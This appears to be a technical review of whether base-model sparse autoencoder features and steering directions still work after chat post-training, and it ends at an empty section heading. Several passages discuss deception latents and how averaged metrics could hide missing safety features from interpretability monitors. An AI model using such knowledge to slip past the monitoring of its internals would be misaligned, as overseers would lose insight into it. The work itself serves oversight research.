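# Do a base model's sparse autoencoder features and steering directions still work after safety training?

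## Activations, dictionaries, steering directions and what "transfer" can mean

Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Post-training then adjusts the same network until it follows instructions, refuses some of them and keeps to a particular character. Researchers who study the inside of these networks often use two tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's internal state into a sum of recognisable parts. A steering direction is a vector that makes some behaviour more or less likely when a researcher adds it to that state. Forward transfer means using an autoencoder or steering direction made on the base model in the post-trained model, and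 backward transfer means the reverse.

Transfer matters partly because reusing autoencoders could save money. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) note in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* that training a new set after every round of fine-tuning may be prohibitively expensive. Transfer also matters for safety. If a direction for harmful behaviour still works after safety training, the training may have left the concept in place and changed only when the model uses it. How strongly the evidence supports that conclusion depends on what "still works" means.

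### The residual stream and directions in it

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its output back to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation.

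The individual entries of an activation seldom mean anything to a human reader. The field's working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts correspond to directions instead. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman". A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) also assumes superposition, the idea that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

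*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak form, that some do. Counterexamples refute the strong form. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, and some represent numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. The weak form has plenty of support, but the evidence covers one concept at a time, and finding a direction for one concept doesn't guarantee that the next has one. Results also depend heavily on how a concept is defined. In a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves, a linear test for black against white stones was right 62–75% of the time, while a test for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only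 for a particular model, layer, definition of the concept and test dataset. A transfer experiment deliberately changes the model, and often changes the dataset too.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations, in order to find directions without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use the TopK variety, which turns an activation x into a list of numbers z and then into a reconstruction x̂:

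z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The SAE first subtracts an offset, b_dec, from the activation x. It then takes the dot product of the result with each of the M rows of the encoder W_enc, where M is much larger than d. Each dot product measures how far the result lies along that row's direction, and b_enc shifts it up or down. TopK keeps the k largest of these M numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec multiplies each remaining number by its own column of d entries, sums the columns and adds b_dec back to give the reconstruction x̂. Galichin and colleagues use M = 65,536 and k = 100, so each reconstruction combines 100 of the dictionary's directions. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂.

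A latent is one entry of the dictionary. Its encoder row determines when it is active, its decoder column is the direction it contributes, and its activation on a token is the corresponding number in z. "Feature" here means the concept a latent appears to represent, which researchers infer from the texts that activate it; much of the literature uses the word for both. Other designs achieve sparsity differently. Templeton and colleagues used an encoder that sets negative numbers to zero, and a training penalty on the size of the remaining ones that pushes most of them to zero too. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents this way on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

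The standard score for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the summed squared error of the reconstructions divided by the summed squared distance of the activations from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and guessing the mean every time scores 1. An SAE can score above 1, and papers then report a negative "explained variance" (1 minus the FVU).

A dictionary captures only part of what a model contains. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. The features in a dictionary also vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and in one case, with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features.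 Training separate SAEs on a base model and its post-trained version will therefore produce many differences that have nothing to do with post-training. Applying one fixed SAE to both models avoids that problem.

### Steering directions

Researchers usually compute a steering direction, or steering vector, without a dictionary. They average a model's activations over examples that show a trait, do the same for examples that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. This method is called the difference in means. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applies it to character traits such as evil and sycophancy, for which the resulting direction is called a persona vector. The researchers prompt a model towards the trait and towards its opposite, and a second language model grades each continuation for the trait and for coherence.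 They drop the continuations that fall short and average the residual stream over the tokens of the rest. Base models do not reliably obey an instruction to be evil, so the prompt for them describes a character, Alex, who intends harm, and asks what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

Subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common and keeps every difference between them. If the evil answers are also longer or angrier, the vector will include length and anger too. How well the label "evil" fits the direction therefore depends on how closely the two groups match in other respects.

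To steer, Moskvoretskii and colleagues add the direction v to the residual stream h at one layer while the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/|v|

Dividing v by its length |v| leaves only its direction. The factor μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and the experimenter chooses c. Scaling by μ matters because adding a vector of length 10 changes an activation of length 20 far more than it changes one of length 200, and activation lengths vary substantially over the course of pre-training. With μ in the formula, c = 0.5 always means adding a vector half as long as the average activation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take μ from the model they are steering, whichever model supplied v. Otherwise a direction from the base model could seem to have less effect after post-training merely because the post-trained model had longer activations. Even with this correction, later layers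 in one model may be more sensitive than those in another to a vector of the same relative size.

The opposite operation is directional ablation, h ← h − r(rᵀh), where r is a direction of length 1. It removes the part of the activation along r and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers can also steer with an SAE by setting one latent to a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest natural activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

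### Post-training, and why transfer is possible at all

Post-training commonly runs in stages, and OLMo-3, the open model in the persona-vector experiments, went through three. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still trains by predicting the next token, but on example conversations, and it learns their format and manner. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or, as in OLMo-3's final stage, from an automatic check,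 such as whether a mathematical result is correct (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR). Chat models also receive each conversation in a template that marks whose turn it is, so comparing a base model on web text with a chat model on templated dialogue changes both the weights and the input.

Transfer might work because each of these stages starts from the weights the previous one left, and the first starts from the base model's. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its coordinate axes are arbitrary. If any rotation Q is applied to everything the layers add to the stream, and its inverse is applied wherever a layer takes input from the stream, the two cancel. The model's output stays the same, although every activation x has become Qx. An SAE trained on x would be useless on Qx. Real models differ slightly from this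 description. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates have special significance, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a standard algorithm for updating weights.

There is no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to end up with the same axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, took nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, and applied an SAE from one copy to the activations of the others. From the second layer onward, the reconstructions were worse than guessing the mean. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, restored explained variance to 0.85–0.99. However, the decoder columns of SAEs from different copies matched closely even without the rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93. This is hard to reconcile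 with a random rotation between the copies, which should have scattered the columns. The preprint is also one independent researcher's work on small models.

However, the broader point does not depend on it. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared image classifiers that differed only in random seed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a fitted rotation raised the correlation between corresponding entries of their internal vectors from 0.005 to 0.902. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) had already found that training the same image autoencoder repeatedly changes the absolute positions of items but preserves the distances between them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) argues from other image autoencoders that a rotation may be too simple a map in some cases. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model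 Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses a fitted affine map, which is a matrix plus an offset, to move SAEs between language models of different sizes.

An SAE or steering direction from a base model can be applied unchanged to its post-trained descendant, without fitting a map between the two. This makes success more informative, because a fitted map could supply part of the correspondence itself. But a shared starting point doesn't guarantee transfer, which depends on how far training moves the weights. In a companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann compared an early and a final checkpoint of one Pythia run and found that the SAE of one failed on the other, with an explained variance of −0.86, until a rotation raised it to 0.73. This was one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and nearly all of pre-training lay between them, which is far more training than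 post-training usually involves. In a case closer to this report's question, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, a small Google model. The weights of these two versions differ by an unusually large amount.

### Four things that "it transfers" can mean

A paper that reports successful transfer may be making any of four claims.

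- Reconstruction: the base model's dictionary rebuilds the post-trained model's activations with little unexplained variance.
- Same meaning: a latent is still active on the same concept as before.
- Same effect: adding the direction still changes behaviour in the same way.
- Same use: the post-trained model itself still activates the direction in the same situations, and its behaviour there depends on it.

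Meaning, effect and use each add something different to reconstruction, and evidence for one of the four is not evidence for the others.

Reconstruction is the easiest form of transfer to measure and the least informative. The score depends only on the sum of the active directions, and in a dictionary of tens of thousands of directions, many different selections add up to nearly the same vector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of those features. In real models, Galichin and colleagues found that one dictionary reconstructed base and chat activations about equally well, although the latents active on the same token often differed. Because the score averages over all variance, it can also hide a small but important failure. If safety training added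 a direction carrying 1% of the variance, a dictionary that missed it completely would score only about 0.01 lower.

A latent can keep its meaning without affecting behaviour, since a concept may be readable from the activations even if no later layer uses it. Templeton and colleagues treat what a latent responds to and whether it influences behaviour as separate hypotheses. One of their latents was active on bugs in several programming languages, which they took as evidence only of what it responds to. They claimed an influence on behaviour only after they forced the latent to a high value on correct code and Claude produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. Lee and colleagues recount a 2024 proof by Park and colleagues that, at a model's last layer, measuring a concept along a direction and changing it along a direction are equivalent under a suitable inner product. The proof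 does not cover the middle layers, where most SAE and steering work takes place.

The difference between a direction having an effect and the model using it matters most for safety. Steering puts the residual stream in a state that the model might never reach by itself, and the Golden Gate experiment shows how far from ordinary operation that state can be. Evidence that the model uses a direction has to come from ordinary prompts. The direction should become active where the behaviour occurs, and ablating it there should change the behaviour. Suppose developers have trained a model not to deceive its users. A latent for deception may still be active when the model processes a story about a swindler, and adding its direction may still produce lies, even though the model's own answers no longer depend on it. Templeton and colleagues give the same warning about the deception-related latents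 they found in Claude, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Alternatively, the model may still use the direction, but only in situations that nobody has tested.

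## Testing whether a base model's dictionary reconstructs a tuned model's activations

To test reconstruction, researchers train an SAE on one layer of the base model (a "base SAE") and insert it at the same layer of the chat model. The SAE encodes each activation x at that layer, its reconstruction x̂ replaces x in the residual stream, and the remaining layers predict the next token from x̂. Researchers then repeat the procedure with a "chat SAE" trained on the chat model. Every SAE loses some information, even on the model it was trained on, so the loss from transfer is how much more the base SAE loses than the chat SAE.

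The test measures three things. The first is next-token loss, the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.70 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 18%, since e^−1.70 ≈ 0.18. The second is unexplained variance, which compares x̂ with x directly. The third is L0, the average number of latents active per token. An SAE that uses more latents can usually reconstruct more accurately, so a comparison is fair only when the L0 values are similar. A sharp rise in L0 also suggests that the activations are unlike those the SAE was built for.

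Loss and unexplained variance can give different results, because unexplained variance depends only on the size of the error, while loss rises only if the error leads later layers to a worse prediction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a large open suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses added loss as its main measure and unexplained variance as a secondary one. It also notes that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

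### The first results

The test in this form goes back to Kissane and colleagues, who in July 2024 applied it to three pairs of models: Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, each with its chat version. They took one middle layer from each (layers 16, 13 and 9) and trained all the SAEs on the Pile, a large public collection of text. For Mistral, this meant 800 million tokens per SAE. They then measured performance on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, without a chat template, and left out a small number of tokens with unusually long activations. In the chat models they found:

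| Chat model | SAE | Active latents per token | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | base | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | chat | 27 | 2.99 | 3.42 | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | base | 18 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | chat | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 79.1% |
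| Gemma v1 2B IT | base | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 | −1,499% |

The usual summary of such results is the share of the loss that the SAE recovers. Kissane and colleagues also measured Mistral's loss with the layer's activations set to zero, which was 10.37, and placed the SAE on a scale between that figure and the loss of the untouched model:

loss recovered = (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 98.85%

The chat SAE recovered 99.01%, so the two SAEs are almost indistinguishable on this scale. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, still reports this metric with the same zeroed baseline.

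This scale makes every SAE look better than it is, because its lower end is a model with no information about the text. Zeroing the layer gives Mistral-7B a loss of 10.37, the same as guessing uniformly among its 32,000 tokens (ln 32,000). Against a gap of 8.67, even a serious error looks small. Post-training raised Mistral's loss on the Pile from 1.51 to 1.70, and an SAE that added the same amount again would still score 97.8%. Kissane and colleagues call the zeroed baseline very unrealistic for the residual stream. They suggest that a fuller evaluation would convert the added loss into an equivalent amount of computing power.

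Chat text shows even more clearly that an SAE can score high on loss recovered while greatly increasing the model's loss. Kissane and colleagues had Mistral-7B Instruct respond to about 50 instructions and inserted the SAEs only in the responses. The model's loss on its own responses was only 0.16, because it had always picked the token with the highest probability. Both SAEs roughly tripled that loss, the base SAE to 0.49 and the chat SAE to 0.46, yet the base SAE's loss recovered was still 97.42%. Neither SAE had been trained on chat-formatted text, so the chat SAE is a weaker standard of comparison here than its name suggests.

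Another reason to be cautious about loss is that an SAE can largely preserve a model's predictions without having learned much about the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with components frozen at random values matched fully trained SAEs on next-token loss, although they explained less of the variance.

The raw numbers for Mistral are less favorable, and they show that the base SAE is a workable but measurably worse substitute for the chat SAE. It adds 0.10 to the loss, compared with 0.08 for the chat SAE. It also leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8%, which is about a quarter more, despite using 25 more latents per token.

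In Qwen, the base SAE explained much less of the chat model's variance than the chat SAE did, yet it added less to the loss (0.24 against 0.43). A plausible explanation is that post-training had made the model worse at predicting web text, with a loss of 2.99 on the Pile against 2.29 for the base model. A base SAE that fails to reproduce what post-training added may push the model back towards its earlier, better predictions. The results on user prompts fit this explanation. Chat models do not learn to predict these prompts during instruction tuning, and inserting the base SAE reduced Qwen's loss on them from 4.20 to 3.69. If this explanation is right, a low loss can be a sign that the SAE has removed part of the chat model's behaviour. Measuring how much the SAE changes the model's predictions would avoid this problem, but *Sanity Checks* found that partly frozen SAEs performed similarly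 to trained ones on that measure too.

Backward transfer, from chat to base, worked for the same two models. The chat SAE explained 52.6% of the variance in base Mistral, against 68.1% for the base SAE, and 69.9% in base Qwen, against 74.4%. Mistral lost more explained variance in backward transfer than in forward transfer (15.5 points against 8.3), while Qwen lost more in forward transfer (16.9 against 4.5). The number of active latents may account for part of this. In each model, the loss was larger in the direction where the transferred SAE used fewer latents than the model's own SAE, and smaller where it used more.

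### Gemma v1 and the unusually long activations

In Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE failed to reconstruct the chat model's activations. It raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12, close to the 12.45 that results from zeroing the layer, and its reconstruction error was about 16 times the variance of the activations. The chat SAE worked well in the chat model, so neither the layer nor the training method explains the failure. Transfer in the other direction was worse. On the base model, the chat SAE activated an average of 6,928 of its 32,768 latents per token and raised the loss to 98.30, far above the loss from guessing tokens uniformly.

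Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure in Gemma v1 2B to the unusually large difference between the base and instruction-tuned weights. Narrower fine-tuning shows the same contrast between model families. In MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral trained on mathematics problems, an SAE from layer 8 of the base model added only 0.16 to the loss, with an explained variance of 0.58. In a version of Gemma v1 2B trained on Python code, a base SAE from layer 6 added 4.21 to the loss, compared with 0.51 in the base model, and its explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27. However, this result does not show that training on code breaks a dictionary, because the Python model was trained from the instruction-tuned Gemma and inherited whatever change had already made transfer fail there.

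Even in this case, where the dictionary failed to reconstruct the model's activations, some of its latents still activated on much the same text as before. The correlation between a latent's activations in the base model and in the Python model averaged only 0.39, but it was above 0.8 for about 10% of the latents examined. For Mistral, the average was 0.958.

Kissane and colleagues excluded a few tokens whose activation vectors are far longer than the rest. An SAE from the other version of a model reconstructs these activations very badly, even where transfer otherwise succeeded, and because the error is squared, a handful of them can dominate the average. In Mistral-7B Instruct, the cut-off was about three times the average length, and 0.22% of tokens exceeded it. About half of those were the marker that opens every text, and nearly all the others were line breaks. In Qwen's chat model,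 all the outliers were among the first ten tokens of a text.

Putting the outliers back lowered the base SAE's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% in Mistral's chat model and from 59.2% to −160.2% in Qwen's. The loss increased less, from 1.80 to 1.84 in Mistral and from 3.23 to 3.69 in Qwen. The chat SAEs' scores barely changed, so the drop came from transferring the base SAE, not from high-norm activations alone.

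A small amount of extra training largely fixed the base SAEs' poor reconstruction of chat-model activations. Kissane and colleagues continued training the Mistral base SAE on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of the Pile, compared with the 800 million tokens they had used for the chat SAE. With outliers included, explained variance rose to 65.4%, compared with 69.4% for the chat SAE, and the number of active latents fell from 170 to 86. For Qwen, 2.5 million tokens brought explained variance to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for the chat SAE. They did not try this on Gemma.

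This is probably the study's most useful result for someone who just needs an SAE for a new chat model. It is weaker evidence about what post-training does to a model, because the extra training can change the dictionary. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the repaired latents were as easy to interpret as those of an SAE trained from scratch.

### Separating new text from new weights

In a chat model that is reading conversations, a base SAE has to cope with both new weights and a kind of text it did not train on. Galichin and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. They trained base SAEs on 2 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training text for six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. In each model they chose an early, a middle and a late layer, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. They then measured unexplained variance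 in three settings:

- the base model reading pre-training text
- the base model reading conversations
- the chat model reading conversations

Unexplained variance rose by about 5% from the first setting to the second, when only the text changed, and by another 2–3% from the second to the third, when only the model changed. The new text therefore increased it more than the new weights did. The paper does not make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases, but the comparison holds either way. The transferred SAEs worked at all three depths.

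Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the chat models' activations from conversations, and the transferred SAEs did about 9% worse than these. Part of that gap again comes from the text, since the base SAEs were not trained on conversations. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from conversations would better isolate the effect of the weights. But the chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base SAEs, so equal training might have widened the gap.

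The two Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little deterioration in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation data in Qwen's pre-training, which would make both the text and the later training less of a change for the model. This explanation fits the finding that the text accounts for most of the loss in quality. However, they did not test it, for example by comparing base models that differ only in how much conversation data they were trained on.

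Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B on the same documents they had used for the base model, but wrapped each document in the chat template as if a user had sent it. They skipped the template tokens that open the user's turn, whose activations have much larger norms than the rest. To compare the SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the model's 42, they had the tuned model write 1,024 responses and inserted each SAE into it in turn. The base SAEs added almost as little loss as the SAEs trained on the tuned model, but compared less well on unexplained variance.

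Lieberum and colleagues speculate that this difference arises because fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly the model uses old features, while also adding some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. Missing those new features would raise a base SAE's unexplained variance but hardly affect the loss. If so, the average loss, like the average variance, can fail to reveal a missing safety feature, because a feature that matters only for dangerous requests hardly affects ordinary responses.

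The smaller Gemma 2 gives a similar result for added loss. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted to suppress biological weapons knowledge in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, for which they had only base SAEs. As a check, they inserted one of these SAEs in both versions and ran 409,000 tokens of web text through them. It added 0.8631 to the base model's loss and 0.8860 to the chat model's, a difference of about 0.02. Post-training therefore did little further damage, but the SAE reconstructed activations poorly in both models. An added loss of 0.88 means that the typical probability of the right token falls by more than half.

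### The deepest layers

Most of these experiments used layers well before the model's output. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included the deepest layer and found that transfer failed there. They used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked positions and fills them in over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. They trained matching SAEs on the base model and its instruction-tuned version at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27, then inserted both kinds in the tuned model. Up to layer 23, the two behaved almost identically. At layer 27, the base model's SAE added more loss than the tuned model's own SAE, and the difference was largest while the model was writing responses to instructions.

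Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model's deepest layer lacks directions that the tuned model needs for following instructions. But the directions could also be the same, with the tuned model combining them in ways the base SAE had not learned to encode. The loss alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In Dream, inserting an SAE at an early layer sometimes reduced the loss, so a small added loss there does not guarantee a faithful reconstruction. Their version of explained variance divides the error by the average squared length of the activations, without subtracting the mean. An SAE that always returned the mean would therefore score above zero, whereas the usual definition gives it zero. These scores cannot be compared with those of Kissane and colleagues, but they can still be used to compare two SAEs in the same model.

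A test on an ordinary left-to-right model supports the same conclusion. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) took an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and applied it to the instruction-tuned version, at the output of the last block (block 27). On 549 items that the model had refused or answered wrongly, explained variance averaged 0.50, and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction averaged 0.72. The paper calls this transfer marginal. Working out how much of the shortfall comes from post-training requires knowing how well the SAE reconstructs the base model's activations at the same block on similar text.

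Such a test can give a high score even when it uses activations from the wrong layer. An earlier check in the same paper gave an explained variance of 0.82 and a cosine similarity of 0.90, but it used activations from after block 23, four blocks before the point the SAE was made for. The paper bases its main argument on an intervention with the SAE's features at the correct layer, which flipped the outcome in all 30 cases. A direction can evidently still change behaviour when the dictionary as a whole reconstructs only half of the variance.

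### Which conditions predict success

The most plausible condition for transfer is that tuning changes the weights only slightly. The one complete failure occurred in Gemma v1, where the base and tuned weights differ most. This makes mechanical sense, because the SAE's encoder and decoder stay fixed while tuning shifts the activations. Neither model family nor size explains the failure, since SAEs do transfer in Gemma 2 2B. But the evidence only compares Gemma v1 with a few other models, and none of these experiments varies the amount of weight change while holding everything else constant.

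Researchers can also compare the two models' activations directly before relying on an SAE. On identical text, their average cosine similarity was 0.66 for Gemma v1 and its Python version, and close to 1 for Mistral and its mathematics version. This check takes little compute, and in both cases it correctly predicted whether the base model's SAE would reconstruct the tuned model's activations. It may be too strict as a general rule, because Galichin and colleagues found good reconstruction even on tokens where base and chat activations differ substantially, which they attribute to feature drift.

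Transfer also depends on depth, but it seems to get worse only near the very end of the network. Galichin and colleagues found good transfer about three quarters of the way through, and Wang and colleagues found it at layer 23 of Dream. The poor results come from the last layer or block, in two models of different kinds. This is reasonable to expect, because the final activations are closest to the choice of the next token, which post-training is meant to change. A middle layer is therefore a better choice for anyone who needs a base SAE to work in a chat model.

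Conversation data in pre-training is the least certain of the three, because it rests on the two Qwen2.5 models and an explanation proposed after the fact. The other Qwen results are inconclusive. In Qwen1.5 0.5B, the base SAE explained 17 points less of the variance than the chat SAE, a larger gap than in Mistral. But the Qwen1.5 test used a different generation of the model and an SAE with fewer active latents. The Qwen3 result comes from the last block, where a poor score has another likely cause.

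The largest model in any of these tests has 9 billion parameters, and none of the tests isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Dream's tuned version, for example, had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. Success in these tests is limited evidence about a much larger model after long reinforcement learning, which might move the weights further or in different directions.

Developers of SAE suites differ on whether to rely on transfer. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models and uses the base version of all but one, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead provides SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on the grounds that these are closer to what people deploy. The model card *gemma scope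 2 4b it* lists SAEs from Google's second Gemma suite for every layer of both the pre-trained and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers can therefore run the transfer test at every layer of a model three times as large as Gemma 2 9B without training new SAEs.

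## Whether tuning leaves activations alone or reuses the same features differently

A base model's dictionary could reconstruct a chat model's activations for either of two reasons. Post-training may hardly change the activations, or it may change them considerably but only by recombining directions the dictionary already contains. Kissane and colleagues attributed transfer to the similarity of the activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that similarity is not enough to explain it and propose feature drift, meaning that post-training changes when and how strongly existing features activate without creating new ones.

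If safety training barely changes a model's activations, what researchers learned about a latent in the base model should still hold when they monitor the tuned model. If training changes how the model uses the same latents, researchers have to check again when each one is active, because a latent that was inactive on dangerous requests before post-training may activate on them afterwards.

### Measuring drift on the tokens that changed most

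Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of their six models on the same 10 million tokens of pre-training text, so any difference between paired activations came from the weights. They rescaled the activations to remove differences in overall size, then kept only the tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. At 0.9, the two vectors are about 26 degrees apart, and if they are equally long, the difference between them is 45% as long as either one. For the median model, 13.0% of tokens fell below this threshold at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer.

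On these tokens they computed two numbers. The Explained Ratio (ER) compares the base SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations:

ER = mean |x_chat − x̂_chat|² / mean |x_chat − x_base|²

The Intersection Ratio (IR) compares the set of latents active in the base model, f_base, with the set active in the chat model, f_chat. It is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

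IR = |f_base ∩ f_chat| / |f_base ∪ f_chat|

In an invented example, latents 1 to 4 are active on a token in the base model, and latents 3 to 6 are active on it in the chat model. The sets share two of six latents, so IR is 2/6, or 0.33. If the SAE's squared error on the chat activation is 1.5 and the squared distance between the two models' activations is 3.0, ER is 0.5.

Across models and layers, ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. Each of these SAEs has 100 active latents per token, so the two models share about 18 of them at an IR of 0.1 and about 67 at an IR of 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the dictionary still describes the changed activations, but with different latents.

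The base SAE captures some of what post-training changed. If it only turned each chat activation back into the matching base activation, its ER would be exactly 1. Scores of 0.3 to 0.7 mean that its reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports the opposite for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Standard fine-tuning pushed the original dictionary's unexplained variance above 1.0 and erased about 80% of its concepts. To counter this, the paper adds a training penalty that encourages changes to stay within what the fixed dictionary can express, which in effect enforces feature drift.

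### What the filter and the TopK rule contribute

An ER below 1 is partly a result of the filter, which discards every token with a cosine above 0.9 and so removes the cases where the denominator is small. For two activations of equal length |x|, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos)|x|², which is 20% of the squared length at a cosine of 0.9 and 4% at 0.98. An SAE whose squared error is always 10% of the squared length would therefore have an ER of 0.5 on a token at 0.9 and 2.5 on a token at 0.98, even though it is equally good on both. Galichin and colleagues do not report either ratio for the discarded tokens.

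Comparing the SAE's errors on both models for the same filtered tokens would be more informative. In the invented example, the error on the chat activation was 1.5. If the error on the base activation was 1.4, the SAE reconstructs both almost equally well. If it was 0.5, the error has tripled, yet ER is 0.5 in both cases. Galichin and colleagues rule out poor reconstruction because the average loss in their transfer tests was small, but that average covers all tokens, so it could stay small even if reconstruction failed seriously on the 13–17% that changed most.

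IR has a different weakness. The TopK rule keeps the 100 largest encoder outputs, and a small disturbance can reorder those near the cut-off. A latent can also drop out when its own value has not changed, because others have overtaken it. If ten new latents enter the top 100, ten old ones must leave, and IR falls to 90/110, or 0.82. So IR needs a noise baseline, an estimate of how many latents would change under a disturbance of the same size that is unrelated to post-training. One could add to each base activation a random vector of the same length as the real base-to-chat difference, then compute both ratios again. Under feature drift, the dictionary should reconstruct the real change much better than the random one.

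Galichin and colleagues do not supply such a baseline, and neither do the later fine-tuning studies discussed below. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) provides the nearest substitute, applying the same overlap formula within single models, without fine-tuning. Mei and Ma edited 1,000 prompts around a fixed phrase and compared the latents active on the phrase's last token before and after each edit, using 27 SAEs from eight models. The overlap was 0.78 after swapping a non-essential word, 0.69 after adding punctuation, and 0.38 after either putting an unrelated sentence in front or wrapping the prompt in a simple format label.

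Galichin and colleagues found lower overlaps than small edits produce, so the effect of a stray comma would not explain them. But many of their overlaps are no lower than the overlap after adding one irrelevant sentence, which changes neither the weights nor the meaning of the phrase. A low IR alone therefore doesn't show that a model has repurposed its features. The comparison is rough because none of Mei and Ma's SAEs used TopK. Mei and Ma also averaged over all prompts, and their overlaps would probably have been even lower if they had kept only the tokens whose activations changed most.

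Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found similar instability when they added adjectives before a noun. Compatible adjectives, such as "yellow" before "shovel", typically switched off 20–60% of the latents active on the noun. The set of active latents can therefore change a great deal even when the concept seems to stay the same. Among the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% had encoder values near zero on the noun, so they had not been strongly suppressed. Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference between overlapping directions explains the whole effect.

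### Stable activations with altered latents

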